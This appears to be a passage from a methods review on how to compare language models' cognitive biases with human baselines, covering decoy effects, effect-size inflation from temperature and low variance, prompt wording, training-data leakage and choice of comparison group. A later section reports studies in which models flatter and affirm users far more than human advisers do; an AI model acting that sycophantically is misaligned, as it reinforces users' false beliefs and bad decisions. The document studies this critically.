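Valkanova and Yordanov can show that GPT-4 violated regularity without a human sample, because adding an inferior candidate raised another candidate's absolute share of the choices. Itzhak and colleagues can also compare a tuned model with its base version without a human sample, provided that a tendency to favor certain positions and choices of the decoy don't distort the scores. These findings are useful to anyone deciding whether to let a model shortlist applicants, regardless of how people would have chosen.

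The norm still needs some thought. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. In a preregistered study with 299,463 calls, they checked whether adding a label changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. It did, by more than the variation between repeated runs, even when the added label received at most 0.1% of the probability. A label similar to the wrong answer raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%, the opposite of what an attraction effect would predict. (These labels were not dominated options like a decoy television, so the study doesn't show that Jev would resist a classic decoy.)

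When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would have required a fall to about 49%. Jev's response was more sensible than following that rule would have been, since rewording a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt the right one. On average, neither original label gained probability, so Jev satisfied regularity. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all the influence of the other labels, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

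## What a model's effect size measures

The decoy studies mostly report shares of choices, which have the same unit for people and models. Many other studies report d, which divides the shift by the standard deviation of the responses. That standard deviation mainly reflects how much individuals differ when the subjects are people, but for a model it usually reflects how much the answers vary across repeated runs of the same prompt, and they often vary very little.

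Suppose an irrelevant number raises estimates by 5 points on a 100-point scale, both in people and in a model. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, their effect size (d) is 0.25. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 2, its d is 2.5. Judged by d, the model would seem ten times as biased as people, although the irrelevant number raised both sets of estimates by the same amount.

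### Small shifts with large effect sizes

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for this. The researchers changed a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour, altering the meaning but keeping the text similar. On Prolific, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o-mini rated each version ten times. This isn't a test of bias, because the rewordings ought to change the ratings, but effect sizes are calculated the same way. The table gives effect sizes calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

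| Change in wording | Human shift | Model shift | Human d | Model d | Model shift ÷ human SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man stops his wife leaving home → leaving earth | 2.94 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Traps to kill stray cats → rats | 4.02 | 2.37 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes | 0.97 | 1.43 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

In the first row, people's ratings moved by almost three points and GPT-4o-mini's by less than a third of a point. The model still has the larger d because its ten ratings of each version were nearly identical. Its d is larger than people's in all three rows, but its ratings moved by more points than theirs only in the last.

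One way to repair the comparison, shown in the last column, is to divide the model's shift by the standard deviation of the people's answers, so that both effects are in the same unit. This requires human answers to the same task, so a team without them should report the raw shift and leave d out.

### When the model gives only one answer

This problem appeared in an extreme form in early attempts to run psychology experiments on GPT models. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, with about 1,000 runs per study. They could analyse only eight of the studies as planned. In the other six, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a key question, which left little or no variation to test. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the answers were nearly uniform,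 as if the question had a correct answer, even when it was about political views or a moral dilemma.

In one of the lost studies, the discount problem with the cheap and the expensive item, all 1,040 runs chose to travel to the other shop, whichever item was discounted. Those answers don't give a useful d, but the raw shift is zero, compared with 17 percentage points for the people in Many Labs 2. In the trolley dilemma, 36% of runs answered that it was permissible to divert the train and none answered that it was permissible to push the man, a shift of 36 points, compared with 54 in people. So GPT-3.5's answers shifted less than people's in both studies, even though the planned statistics were unusable.

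GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of the eight analysable studies. It also agreed with Many Labs 2 in three, though not the same three. In one study, participants chose which of two parents should get custody of a child, or which should be denied it. One parent was average and the other had striking good and bad points. In the original study, the striking parent was more likely both to get custody and to be denied it (d = 0.35). Many Labs 2 found a small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.13), while GPT-3.5's effect was in the original direction (d = 2.11). The model therefore "replicates human behaviour" when the baseline is the original study, but not when it is the replication.

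These percentages are based only on direction and statistical significance, so they don't show differences in d, which can be large. GPT-3.5 counts as having replicated the less-is-better effect (the gifts of a scarf and a coat), but its d was 9.25, compared with 0.78 in Many Labs 2. We can tell little from a d that large about how far the ratings moved, because d also depends on their standard deviation. A two-point shift would produce a d of that size if the standard deviation were about 0.2, but a d of only 1.3 if it were 1.5.

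Cui, Li and Zhou later ran a much larger set of published experiments on GPT-4. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, often with larger effect sizes than people showed, and sometimes gave significant results where the original study found none. Smaller variation between answers would produce both patterns even if GPT-4 reacted no more strongly than people, so the larger effect sizes alone don't show amplified bias.

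GPT-4 did worse on interactions, in which one factor changes the size of another's effect, reproducing 46% to 63% of them. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of six attempts to replicate social science experiments with models, mentions a rate of 27% for interactions. Models therefore predict whether a bias exists better than they predict which people or conditions make it larger.

### One model run a thousand times

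A thousand human participants are a thousand different people. A thousand runs of one model are more like one person who answers the same question a thousand times and forgets each answer. The variation between those answers depends heavily on a setting called temperature. Models write text in tokens, and for each possible next token $i$ the model computes a score $z_i$. The probability of choosing that token is

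$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token almost certain, and a high one gives the others more of a chance.

Suppose a model can rate something 6 or 7. In one condition the score for 7 is higher by 1, and in the other the score for 6 is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 7 in 73% of runs in the first condition and 27% in the second, so its average rating shifts by 0.46 points and d is 1.0. At 0.5, the shift is 0.76 points and d is 2.4. At 0.1, the shift is a full point and d is about 150, although 1,000 runs per condition would usually show no variation within either condition. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 leaves the model's scores unchanged, but it roughly doubles the raw shift and multiplies d by about 150.

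When a question has two possible answers, the log odds are the difference between their scores divided by the temperature $T$. The log odds ratio between conditions is therefore also proportional to $1/T$. Researchers calculate d from that ratio with the logistic conversion, which keeps the proportion, so halving the temperature doubles d.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave the same 14 studies to GPT-4o and three small open models. They collected 1,000 responses per setting and used up to four temperatures. Their results for Mistral 7B on the discount problem follow the formula almost exactly. The human effect in Many Labs 2 was d = 0.40.

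| Temperature | Odds ratio | d | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 0.41 | about equally biased |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | 0.20 | half as biased |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 0.13 | one-third as biased |

Someone could get any of these verdicts by choosing the temperature, and no setting is the "human" one. For deciding whether to use a model, the sensible temperature is the one it will run at.

At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effect sizes above 4 in magnitude. The largest, 21.55, came from GPT-4o on a question about how much praise or blame a businessman deserves for a side effect of his decision, compared with a human d of 1.75.

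Temperature can even reverse an effect. People think a teacher is slightly more likely to call on them if they have come to class unprepared (d = 0.18 in Many Labs 2). GPT-4o's d was also 0.18 at a temperature of 0.5, but it was −0.17 at 1.0. Llama 3 8B's d rose from −4.42 at 0.1 to 0.17 at 1.0. Such reversals are possible because at a low temperature a model gives mostly its most likely answer in each condition. At a higher temperature it gives less likely answers more often, and these may differ between conditions in the opposite direction.

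Saynova and colleagues asked whether models can predict which findings will replicate in people, and here the direction of an effect was still informative. At every temperature, Llama reproduced only effects that Many Labs 2 had also confirmed, although it missed at least half of the confirmed effects. A model may therefore help researchers choose which studies to repeat, even if it gives no usable estimate of the effect's size.

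#### Giving each run a personality

Researchers often give each run a persona, a short description of the person it should answer as, to try to make the runs differ as people do. *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, by Wong and Maier, tested this on Many Labs 2 studies with personas that covered personality as well as demographics. In its pilot results, personas made the average variance in the answers 2.4 times as large. The share of studies in which the models agreed with Many Labs 2 on direction and significance rose from 7.7% to 37.5%.

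A variance 2.4 times as large means a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large, so d falls by roughly a third if the shift stays the same. GPT-3.5's d of 9.25 on the gift question would still be about 6. Personas also don't always add variation where there is none. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random combinations of age, race, religion and other characteristics, it still answered in all 982 runs that pushing the man in front of the trolley was impermissible.

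Even when personas work, the experimenter who writes them decides how much they vary. A wider range of personas produces a larger standard deviation and a smaller d, so the effect size partly measures the experimenter's idea of how much people differ.

Personas also make the number of participants harder to interpret. Hoq and Weninger paired every answer from 522 people with an answer from a model given a description of that person, with the temperature set to zero. At that setting, the model gives the same answer for two people who have the same description and saw the same headline and label. The analysis counts these answers as two observations, but the second adds no information.

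A sample could instead consist of different models, each counted once. Its standard deviation would reflect differences between models, and its d would describe models as a group. Such a sample would suit a claim about "AI" better than a thousand runs of GPT-3.5 would, although 20 models trained by a few companies on much the same text would be far from independent.

### Newer models as stand-ins for people

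Hoq and Weninger's experiment also shows how much the choice of model matters when the analysis is the same for everyone. People rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some saw each headline labeled with an AI system's verdict. The models were GPT-5.2 and two small open ones, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B.

The labels raised the ratings of people and of all three models. Hoq and Weninger measure this effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation the labels account for once other factors in the analysis are set aside. It was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Gemma and 0.168 for Llama. These convert to d values of roughly 0.11, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.90.

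Partial eta squared has the same weakness as d, because it rises when answers vary little for other reasons. Llama's ratings did not depend on whether a headline suited the politics of the person it was imitating, which removed one source of variation. Hoq and Weninger report the effect of politics as a difference in points. People rated headlines from their own side 0.50 points higher than those from the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and about zero for Llama. Llama was therefore far more sensitive than people to the labels but not sensitive to politics, while GPT-5.2 was close to people on both.

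A model can get the average right even when its individual answers don't resemble people's. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave several models nine experiments on business decisions such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the effects, for instance that managers order more when they finance the stock themselves than when customers do. But the spread and shape of the models' answers frequently differed from people's. Zhang and colleagues measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move to match the other.

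An average shift can hide how much individuals differ in bias. Suppose half the people in an experiment raise their estimate by 20 points after seeing an irrelevant number, and the other half ignore it. A model that raises its estimate by 10 points every time has the same average shift, but it is less biased than half of the people and more biased than the rest, so it isn't a good imitation of any of them.

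Adjusting temperature and related settings brought the models' answers closer to people's, and sometimes let small models match larger ones. Asking the models to reason step by step improved the match in some experiments and worsened it in others. But if a team adjusts the temperature until the model's spread matches people's, and then reports that their effect sizes agree, the agreement comes partly from fitting the model to the human data. To avoid this, the team would need to choose the settings on some tasks and test them on others.

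### More runs don't average out the wording

The standard error of a model's result usually describes only what would happen if someone ran the same prompt again. It leaves out how much the result would change with a different but equally reasonable prompt. If a study uses $m$ wordings and runs each one $n$ times per condition, the standard error of the average shift is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_w^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mn}}$$

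Here $\tau_w$ is the standard deviation of the true shift across wordings, and $v$ is the variance of the difference between two answers, one from each condition. Adding runs shrinks only the second term.

Suppose $\tau_w$ is 10 percentage points and the choices are close to evenly split. A team that runs one wording 1,000 times per condition has a standard error of about 10 points, although its paper would probably report 2. A team that runs ten wordings 100 times each per condition collects the same number of answers and has a standard error of about 4 points. A $\tau_w$ of 10 points is plausible, given that paraphrases in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment changed the framing effect by 7 to 50 points.

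The order of the answers can matter even more than the phrasing. When asked for its political views, GPT-3.5 answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, it answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. In more than 99% of runs, it gave the businessman the highest level of praise for a helpful side effect, but with the order reversed, it gave him none in 96%. Each result looks extremely precise, and a thousand more runs would have made it look even more precise. Six of the nine "correct answers" that Park and colleagues checked held when the order was reversed.

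Models can also react too little to wording. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original descriptions in Schröder and colleagues' study, but 0.53 on the reworded ones. Rewording a description moved people's average rating by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The model gave similar ratings to campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and campaigning to release rightfully convicted ones.

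A small framing effect in such a model would be weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that responds too little to changes in meaning can pass a framing test by accident. A test could guard against this by including changes that ought to matter, such as a different number of lives saved, and checking whether the answers change.

It also means that giving people and models identical text doesn't remove the uncertainty about wording. Schröder and colleagues found that rewording the text often shifts people's and models' responses by different amounts, which changes the difference between them. A comparison therefore needs to test both on several wordings.

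### When a model has read about the bias

A language model's training data may include the paper that describes how people behave in a psychology experiment, which human participants have usually not read. The model's answers can then depend on the published human results as well as on the task.

Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that this can happen when the results are in the prompt. The abstract of the meta-analysis with the highest human average raised GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient from 1.09 to 1.79, while the abstract with the lowest average gave 1.04. Giving GPT-4o the full papers instead narrowed the range to 1.08 to 1.52. The abstracts made much less difference to the open model Qwen 2.5, which had coefficients of 1.17 and 1.05.

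The papers describe loss aversion as a bias, so the models were not following advice. But they were prompted to answer using only the information provided, which makes it hard to tell whether they were imitating people or following the experimenter's instructions.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented study in which people were either loss averse or inclined to seek gains, then offered the models the same gambles. Qwen's coefficient was 1.74 after the loss-averse version and about 0.93 after the gain-seeking one. GPT-4o's went from about 1.24 to 1.07. The models gave the invented study practically the same weight whether it had 10,583 participants or 43.

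The models also copied behaviour that revealed no preference for either currency. They were told that two currencies had equal value and that people chose 12 units of one over 11 of the other. Anyone who wants more money would make that choice, but the models went on to favour the currency people had chosen.

None of this shows that a paper has the same influence when it appeared only in a model's training data, and GPT-4o's result suggests that it often doesn't. GPT-4o's training data very probably included many statements that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, yet its coefficient without an abstract was 1.09. GPT-3.5 didn't reproduce the well-known result of the discount problem either. Leakage from the literature is a risk to check for in each test, and it is greatest when the model can search the web or the prompt quotes earlier research.

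On the disease problem, a model that simply repeated the famous percentages would look exactly as biased as people in the 1981 study and far more biased than people in the Many Labs replication. Neither comparison would show how the model handles a choice it hasn't read about. The model would also reproduce any exaggeration in the original human estimate.

Experimenters can look for this by separately varying whether the prompt names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and whether the task uses the textbook story or an invented one with the same structure. An effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment suggests that the model is supplying the behaviour it associates with the name. An effect that comes from remembering specific results should shrink with the invented story. If it doesn't, the model may still have learned the general lesson that people avoid risk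 when a text mentions gains and accept it when the text mentions losses.

Invented content can change the task, especially in anchoring. A person or model asked for the height of Mount Everest has some knowledge to weigh against a misleading number. If the question is about the yearly output of a mine that doesn't exist, the number in the question is the only information available, so an answer close to it is reasonable. Human averages for Everest can't serve as the baseline for the mine question, so people would have to answer that question too.

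The same issue arises more directly when developers deliberately train a model on human answers. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. If a bias test used one of those experiments, a close match with people could just mean that Centaur had learned the answers. Schröder and colleagues' rewordings were new, and the training made almost no difference on them. Ratings moved by an average of 1.25 points for Centaur, 1.18 for the original Llama and 2.20 for people.

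## Which people a model should be compared with

A paper that calls a model more biased than people has usually compared it with students or members of an online panel. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to specify which human population serves as their reference. Researchers also need to justify that choice, because a human baseline that suits one claim about a model can be useless for another.

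### Adults in general, panel members and students

A representative sample of adults is the natural choice for a claim about people in general. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They would use it to compare AI systems with people on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and attention. They want a wide range of people, but they limit the sample to adults with this level of education because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education.

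That reasoning concerns what people can do. Burnell and colleagues leave aside a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, and most cognitive biases are tendencies. Someone who left school at 15 can still be misled by the preselected option on a pension form, so there is no obvious reason to exclude that person from a claim about adults in general. The education rule might also change the baseline. In the panel studies by Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, people who did better on intelligence tests showed stronger framing effects. If more educated people also tend to score higher on those tests, leaving out the least educated adults would raise the human framing effect and make a model look less biased.

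Online panels are the cheapest way to find people who will read the exact text that the model reads. Framing and default effects differ so much between MTurk and Prolific that a paper should name its panel in the conclusion as well as in the methods section. For some claims, panel members are the right people to compare with the model. For example, a company that pays MTurk workers to label text and wants to replace them with a model should compare the model with those workers.

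Most published effect sizes come from students, which is the argument for comparing models with them. A team testing whether a model reproduces a published result should compare it with people like those in the original study. However, effect sizes measured in students may be too high for adults in general.

### Professionals and the people who decide now

Evaluators who test models for dangerous knowledge usually want a comparison with experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under this standard, an evaluator who uses a human baseline must at least state the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, the evaluator must also describe how they recruited participants and disclose anything that could have skewed the sample, such as drawing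 all the experts from one research group.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that "expert" can mean many things. In an invented example of good reporting, specialists score 71.2% on questions in their own field and 58.3% on questions outside it, so the same people give a higher expert baseline when the questions are in their field.

Expert performance is a sensible threshold for a dangerous ability, because a model that reaches it might give novices help that previously only an expert could give. Biases have no such threshold. A nursing qualification shows that someone knows about nursing, but researchers would have to test whether nurses are less influenced than laypeople by an irrelevant number or a decoy option. A model that is less biased than professionals could still be more biased than laypeople.

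The person who makes a decision now may have no training for it, as may be true of a shop manager who chooses new staff. In a large firm, two interviewers may correct each other's first impressions, so the fair comparison is with the pair. Sometimes nobody makes the decision. If a firm receives 5,000 applications and reads only the first 300, having a model read the other 4,700 should be compared with leaving them unread.

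Only a comparison with current practice shows what would change if the model were used instead. This baseline is the hardest to obtain, since a hospital may have just six recruiters, and their results may not apply to the hospital across town. It can also set a low standard, because a model could be less biased than an employer's current recruiters and still discriminate illegally.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to benchmarks that compare a model working alone with a person working alone, because they think such benchmarks treat replacing people as the goal. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate on its own could make the person and the model do worse together, because people struggled to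 predict what a more complex model would do. Kulveit and colleagues would still use standalone tests for basic screening, and reserve tests with real users mainly for systems close to deployment.

Their argument applies well to biases, because a model's bias may differ from that of the people it advises. In BIT's subscription experiment, the decoy appeared to have a much larger effect on people who saw Gemini's advice than on people who saw none. Testing Gemini alone could not have measured this difference. When a person will make the final choice, researchers should compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

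### Giving people and models the same conditions

A comparison class includes the conditions people work under. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and models the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools. Under STREAM, evaluators must report how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also report how they motivated people and how long a typical question took. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group gives an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. On a bias test, careless answers can make people look either more or less biased than they are.

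A team that tested people with two answer options and a model with four or five could create an accuracy gap of about 20 percentage points from the format alone. Kang and colleagues asked all their image questions with two options, then took 192 of them that came from tests with more options and gave them to other people with the original options. Accuracy with the original options was 16 to 21 points lower for people and 18 to 26 points lower for the models.

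Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three companies' reports against the STREAM reporting standard and found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores. When they added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On a virology test, however, the experts had to identify every correct answer in a list, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer, but 35% and 44% respectively when they had to identify every correct one.

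Researchers can easily give people the same instructions as the model, but people may also need practice with the screen and the answer scale. If the model's prompt includes three solved examples, people should see the same three. However, practice can spoil a bias test that words the same problem in two ways if it lets people recognise the problem when they see the other wording.

**Incentives.** An experimenter can pay people for good answers but can only tell a model about a bonus, as Wu and colleagues did in the hiring game. Mentioning the bonus makes it part of the model's task, and it may not affect the model as real money affects people. Testing both people and models with and without the bonus would show how much it matters to each.

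A ten-second time limit puts pressure on a person but not on a model that answers in two seconds. The nearest equivalent for a model is a limit on reasoning tokens, but there is no accepted rate for converting tokens into seconds. A team could test people and models under several limits and check whether the conclusion changes.

Testing people and models under identical conditions is best for claims about human-likeness, because it rules out the conditions as an explanation for any difference. But it can mislead a team that is deciding whether to replace a person with a model. A recruiter can phone a former employer, and a deployed model may be able to search a database. A test that forbids both is fair, but it doesn't reflect how either would work on the job, as a test used to support a claim about replacement should.

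An experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, shows that a model can answer a test question very differently from how it advises people in real use. When they asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide a £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity, it gave the charity everything in 20 of 20 runs. When it discussed the same choice with real people and suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers. The model therefore looks far more generous than people when asked directly, but almost the same in conversation.

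### Comparing a model with the norm alone

Some claims about bias need no human baseline. If a model rates the same CV differently when only the applicant's name changes, it violates the norm that names shouldn't affect ratings, however people would have rated the CV. Comparing the model with a norm also avoids having to decide who counts as "people". But this comparison can't show whether the model would improve on current practice, and it relies on the norm being right, which is open to dispute in cases such as the hiring game.

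Under STREAM, an evaluator who leaves out a human baseline must explain why it would be infeasible or uninformative and give readers another point of comparison. A team studying biases could seldom claim that a baseline is infeasible, since a framing question takes a few minutes and is safe to give to anyone. It could more often argue that a baseline would be uninformative because no human result would change its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with other models. If each new model is only slightly worse than the last, nobody may notice that the absolute level has become alarming.

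### One hiring tool, three claims

If these arguments are right, the people a model is compared with should depend on the claim being made. We can test this idea with a hypothetical hospital that wants a model to choose which nurse to interview from a short list. Sometimes the list includes a weak candidate who acts as a decoy, as in Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment. The table gives invented results for how much the decoy raises the target candidate's share of the choices.

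| Who chooses | What they read | Rise in target's share |
|---|---|---|
| The model | full applications | 12 points |
| The hospital's recruiters | full applications | 5 points |
| The model | two-line summaries | 15 points |
| A representative sample of adults | two-line summaries | 15 points |
| Students | two-line summaries | 22 points |

If the claim is that the model can replace the recruiters, the relevant figures are 12 and 5, and the model is more biased than the recruiters. If the recruiters would still make the final decision, the hospital also needs to know how they choose after seeing the model's recommendation.

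The summaries are good enough for a claim about human-likeness because everyone read the same text. The model is about as biased as adults in general and less biased than students. A psychologist who wanted to use the model to predict how recruiters behave would need recruiters in the sample, because a model that matches the general public may not match recruiters.

The harm a model does can be measured against the norm alone, but deciding whether to adopt the model also requires comparing it with the current decision-makers. In 1,000 vacancies with such a decoy, the model would give the target about 120 interviews that it would not otherwise have given. An applicant who lost one of those interviews is no better off because students would have done worse. The hospital's own recruiters would misdirect about 50 interviews, so switching to the model would add about 70.

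So the rule mostly works, but a single decision can involve more than one claim. The rule can also be abused. A company selling this model could truthfully advertise it as no more biased than the average adult, although the hospital's recruiters are much less biased. Choosing the claim and the comparison class before collecting any data would make that harder. STREAM similarly requires evaluators to say what evidence would have changed their conclusions and, for full credit, whether they registered this in advance.

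### Sycophancy and the people on Reddit

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. AI safety researchers test for it because it can reinforce false beliefs and bad decisions. Testing for it requires a standard for how much is too much, and several studies base theirs on human replies to people asking for advice.

In the best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. Among human replies that clearly took a side, 39% endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do. The models did so about 87% of the time, more than twice as often. The average gap on these requests was 48 percentage points, and the gaps for individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points, according to the technology news site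 The Decoder. The abstract's statement that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans" also refers to percentage points. Read as a relative increase, it would put the models' rate at only about 58%.

According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the human replies were top-voted answers on the discussion site Reddit and columns by professional advice writers, and they "likely reflect prevailing American norms". A top-voted answer is one that many onlookers liked, and its author was usually writing to a stranger in public. These replies therefore represent advice that a forum rewards. They may be a poor guide to what someone would hear from a friend, who has to live with the consequences of being blunt.

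Cheng, Lee and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is zero because the researchers selected only posts on which the forum's verdict went against the poster, but individual readers may have disagreed with that verdict. If 30% of readers would have sided with the poster in each case, the gap between models and readers would be 21 points instead of the published 51. According to Stanford University's summary of the study (2026), the headline figure of 49% covers both the advice requests and the Reddit conflicts, so it partly depends on this zero.

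*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of eight models, shows that the gap also depends on which behaviour counts as sycophantic. It used the same kinds of advice requests and human replies.

| Behaviour | Human replies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Offers emotional validation | 22% | 76% |
| Uses indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only indirect action, such as ways of coping | 17% | 53% |
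| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 60% | 90% |

Cheng, Yu and colleagues say they don't treat the human answers as correct. That caution is sensible, because comforting someone or phrasing advice gently is often good manners. The models replied differently from these people, but calling the whole difference excessive requires a further argument.

#### Advisers in a live chat

Maier and colleagues argue that Reddit is a poor baseline because its users tend to be argumentative. They recruited people from Prolific to discuss the £97 donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and gave both kinds of adviser similar instructions. ChatGPT explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. ChatGPT openly challenged the plans in 0% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 3%.

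The 40-point gap shows that Reddit's bluntness can't fully explain the difference between models and people. But some of the gap may come from effort. The human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation and ChatGPT wrote 525, which gave it far more room to say something approving. Only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed their adviser was human, although participants' ratings of their advisers were much the same among those who did.

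The participants themselves rated ChatGPT's advice as more sycophantic (d = 0.63). *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the tests it reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy, so these ratings are a useful addition. The paper suggests calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" when a test doesn't measure this perception. However, the participants knew they were talking to an AI, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expected of it.

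People also shift their advice to please others. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which 346 people in total advised a fictitious partner on whether properties were worth more or less than a stated price. After seeing the partner's opinion, the advisers moved their advice towards it, even when they were paid for accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) adds that human flattery depends on the flatterer's personality, knowledge and social position. A baseline taken from employees advising their managers would therefore differ from one taken from strangers on a forum, and neither would represent people in general.

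A claim about models replacing human advisers should rest on a comparison with whoever the user would have asked instead, perhaps a partner, a friend or a therapist. None of these studies tested such people on the questions that users bring to models. Maier and colleagues' live chats are better suited to a claim about how humanlike a model is, at least for strangers discussing a donation.

#### Measuring sycophancy without people

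Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compare each model with itself because its moral standards may differ from people's. They compare the model's verdict on an unnamed narrator who describes a conflict with its reply when the same text comes from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 94% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 did so in 58%. When the text came from the user, between 28% and 46% of the critical verdicts disappeared, depending on the model. This method separates sycophancy from general leniency, but only the first prompt asked for an evaluation, so some of the criticism may have disappeared because nobody had asked for it.

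Other researchers use different norms:

- *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts a model as sycophantic if it sides with both people in the same conflict when each tells their own version. That is inconsistent whatever people do, unless neither person did anything wrong.
- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures how many of the considerations a chatbot raises support the user's initial leaning. The average was 62%. An even split is a fair norm only if users don't already tend to lean towards the option with more in its favour.

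A test of harm can also measure how advice affects the person who receives it. In the live experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But the researchers had told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation, and it can't show whether approval made people less willing to make amends than balanced advice or no advice would have. Maier and colleagues did include a group that received no advice. Its members donated £30.40 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £25.80 after ChatGPT's, and none of the differences was statistically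 significant.

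## How to place a model within the spread of human results

After a team chooses which people to compare its model with, it still has to decide what counts as more biased than those people. It could require the model's effect to be larger than their average effect, or so large that hardly any group of them would show one as large. A model can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

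### A procedure

A team could go through these steps:

1. Before collecting data, write down the claim, the comparison class, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. List the features of the people and the task over which the claim should hold.
3. Choose several human samples and several wordings that cover those features.
4. Give people and the model identical materials, and run each wording many times on the model.
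5. Report the raw shift for every human sample and every wording before reporting any d.
6. Estimate the human average, its standard error and tau.
7. Compare the model with the human average and with the range expected of a new human sample, allowing for the model's own uncertainty.

The second and third steps follow an idea from *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, by Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, who treat each experiment as a point in a space of possible experiments. The dimensions of this space are the features of the task and the participants. Researchers usually pick a point without describing the space, which makes their results hard to combine. Almaatouq and colleagues propose mapping the space first and then sampling experiments from it.

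The different wordings of a prompt must still pose the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Adding detail would break this rule and can change the result, since Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts improved models' resistance to bias by up to 14.9%. Paraphrases that follow the rule can also change the result. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), three wordings of the same instructions changed two models' agreement with human results by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the study.

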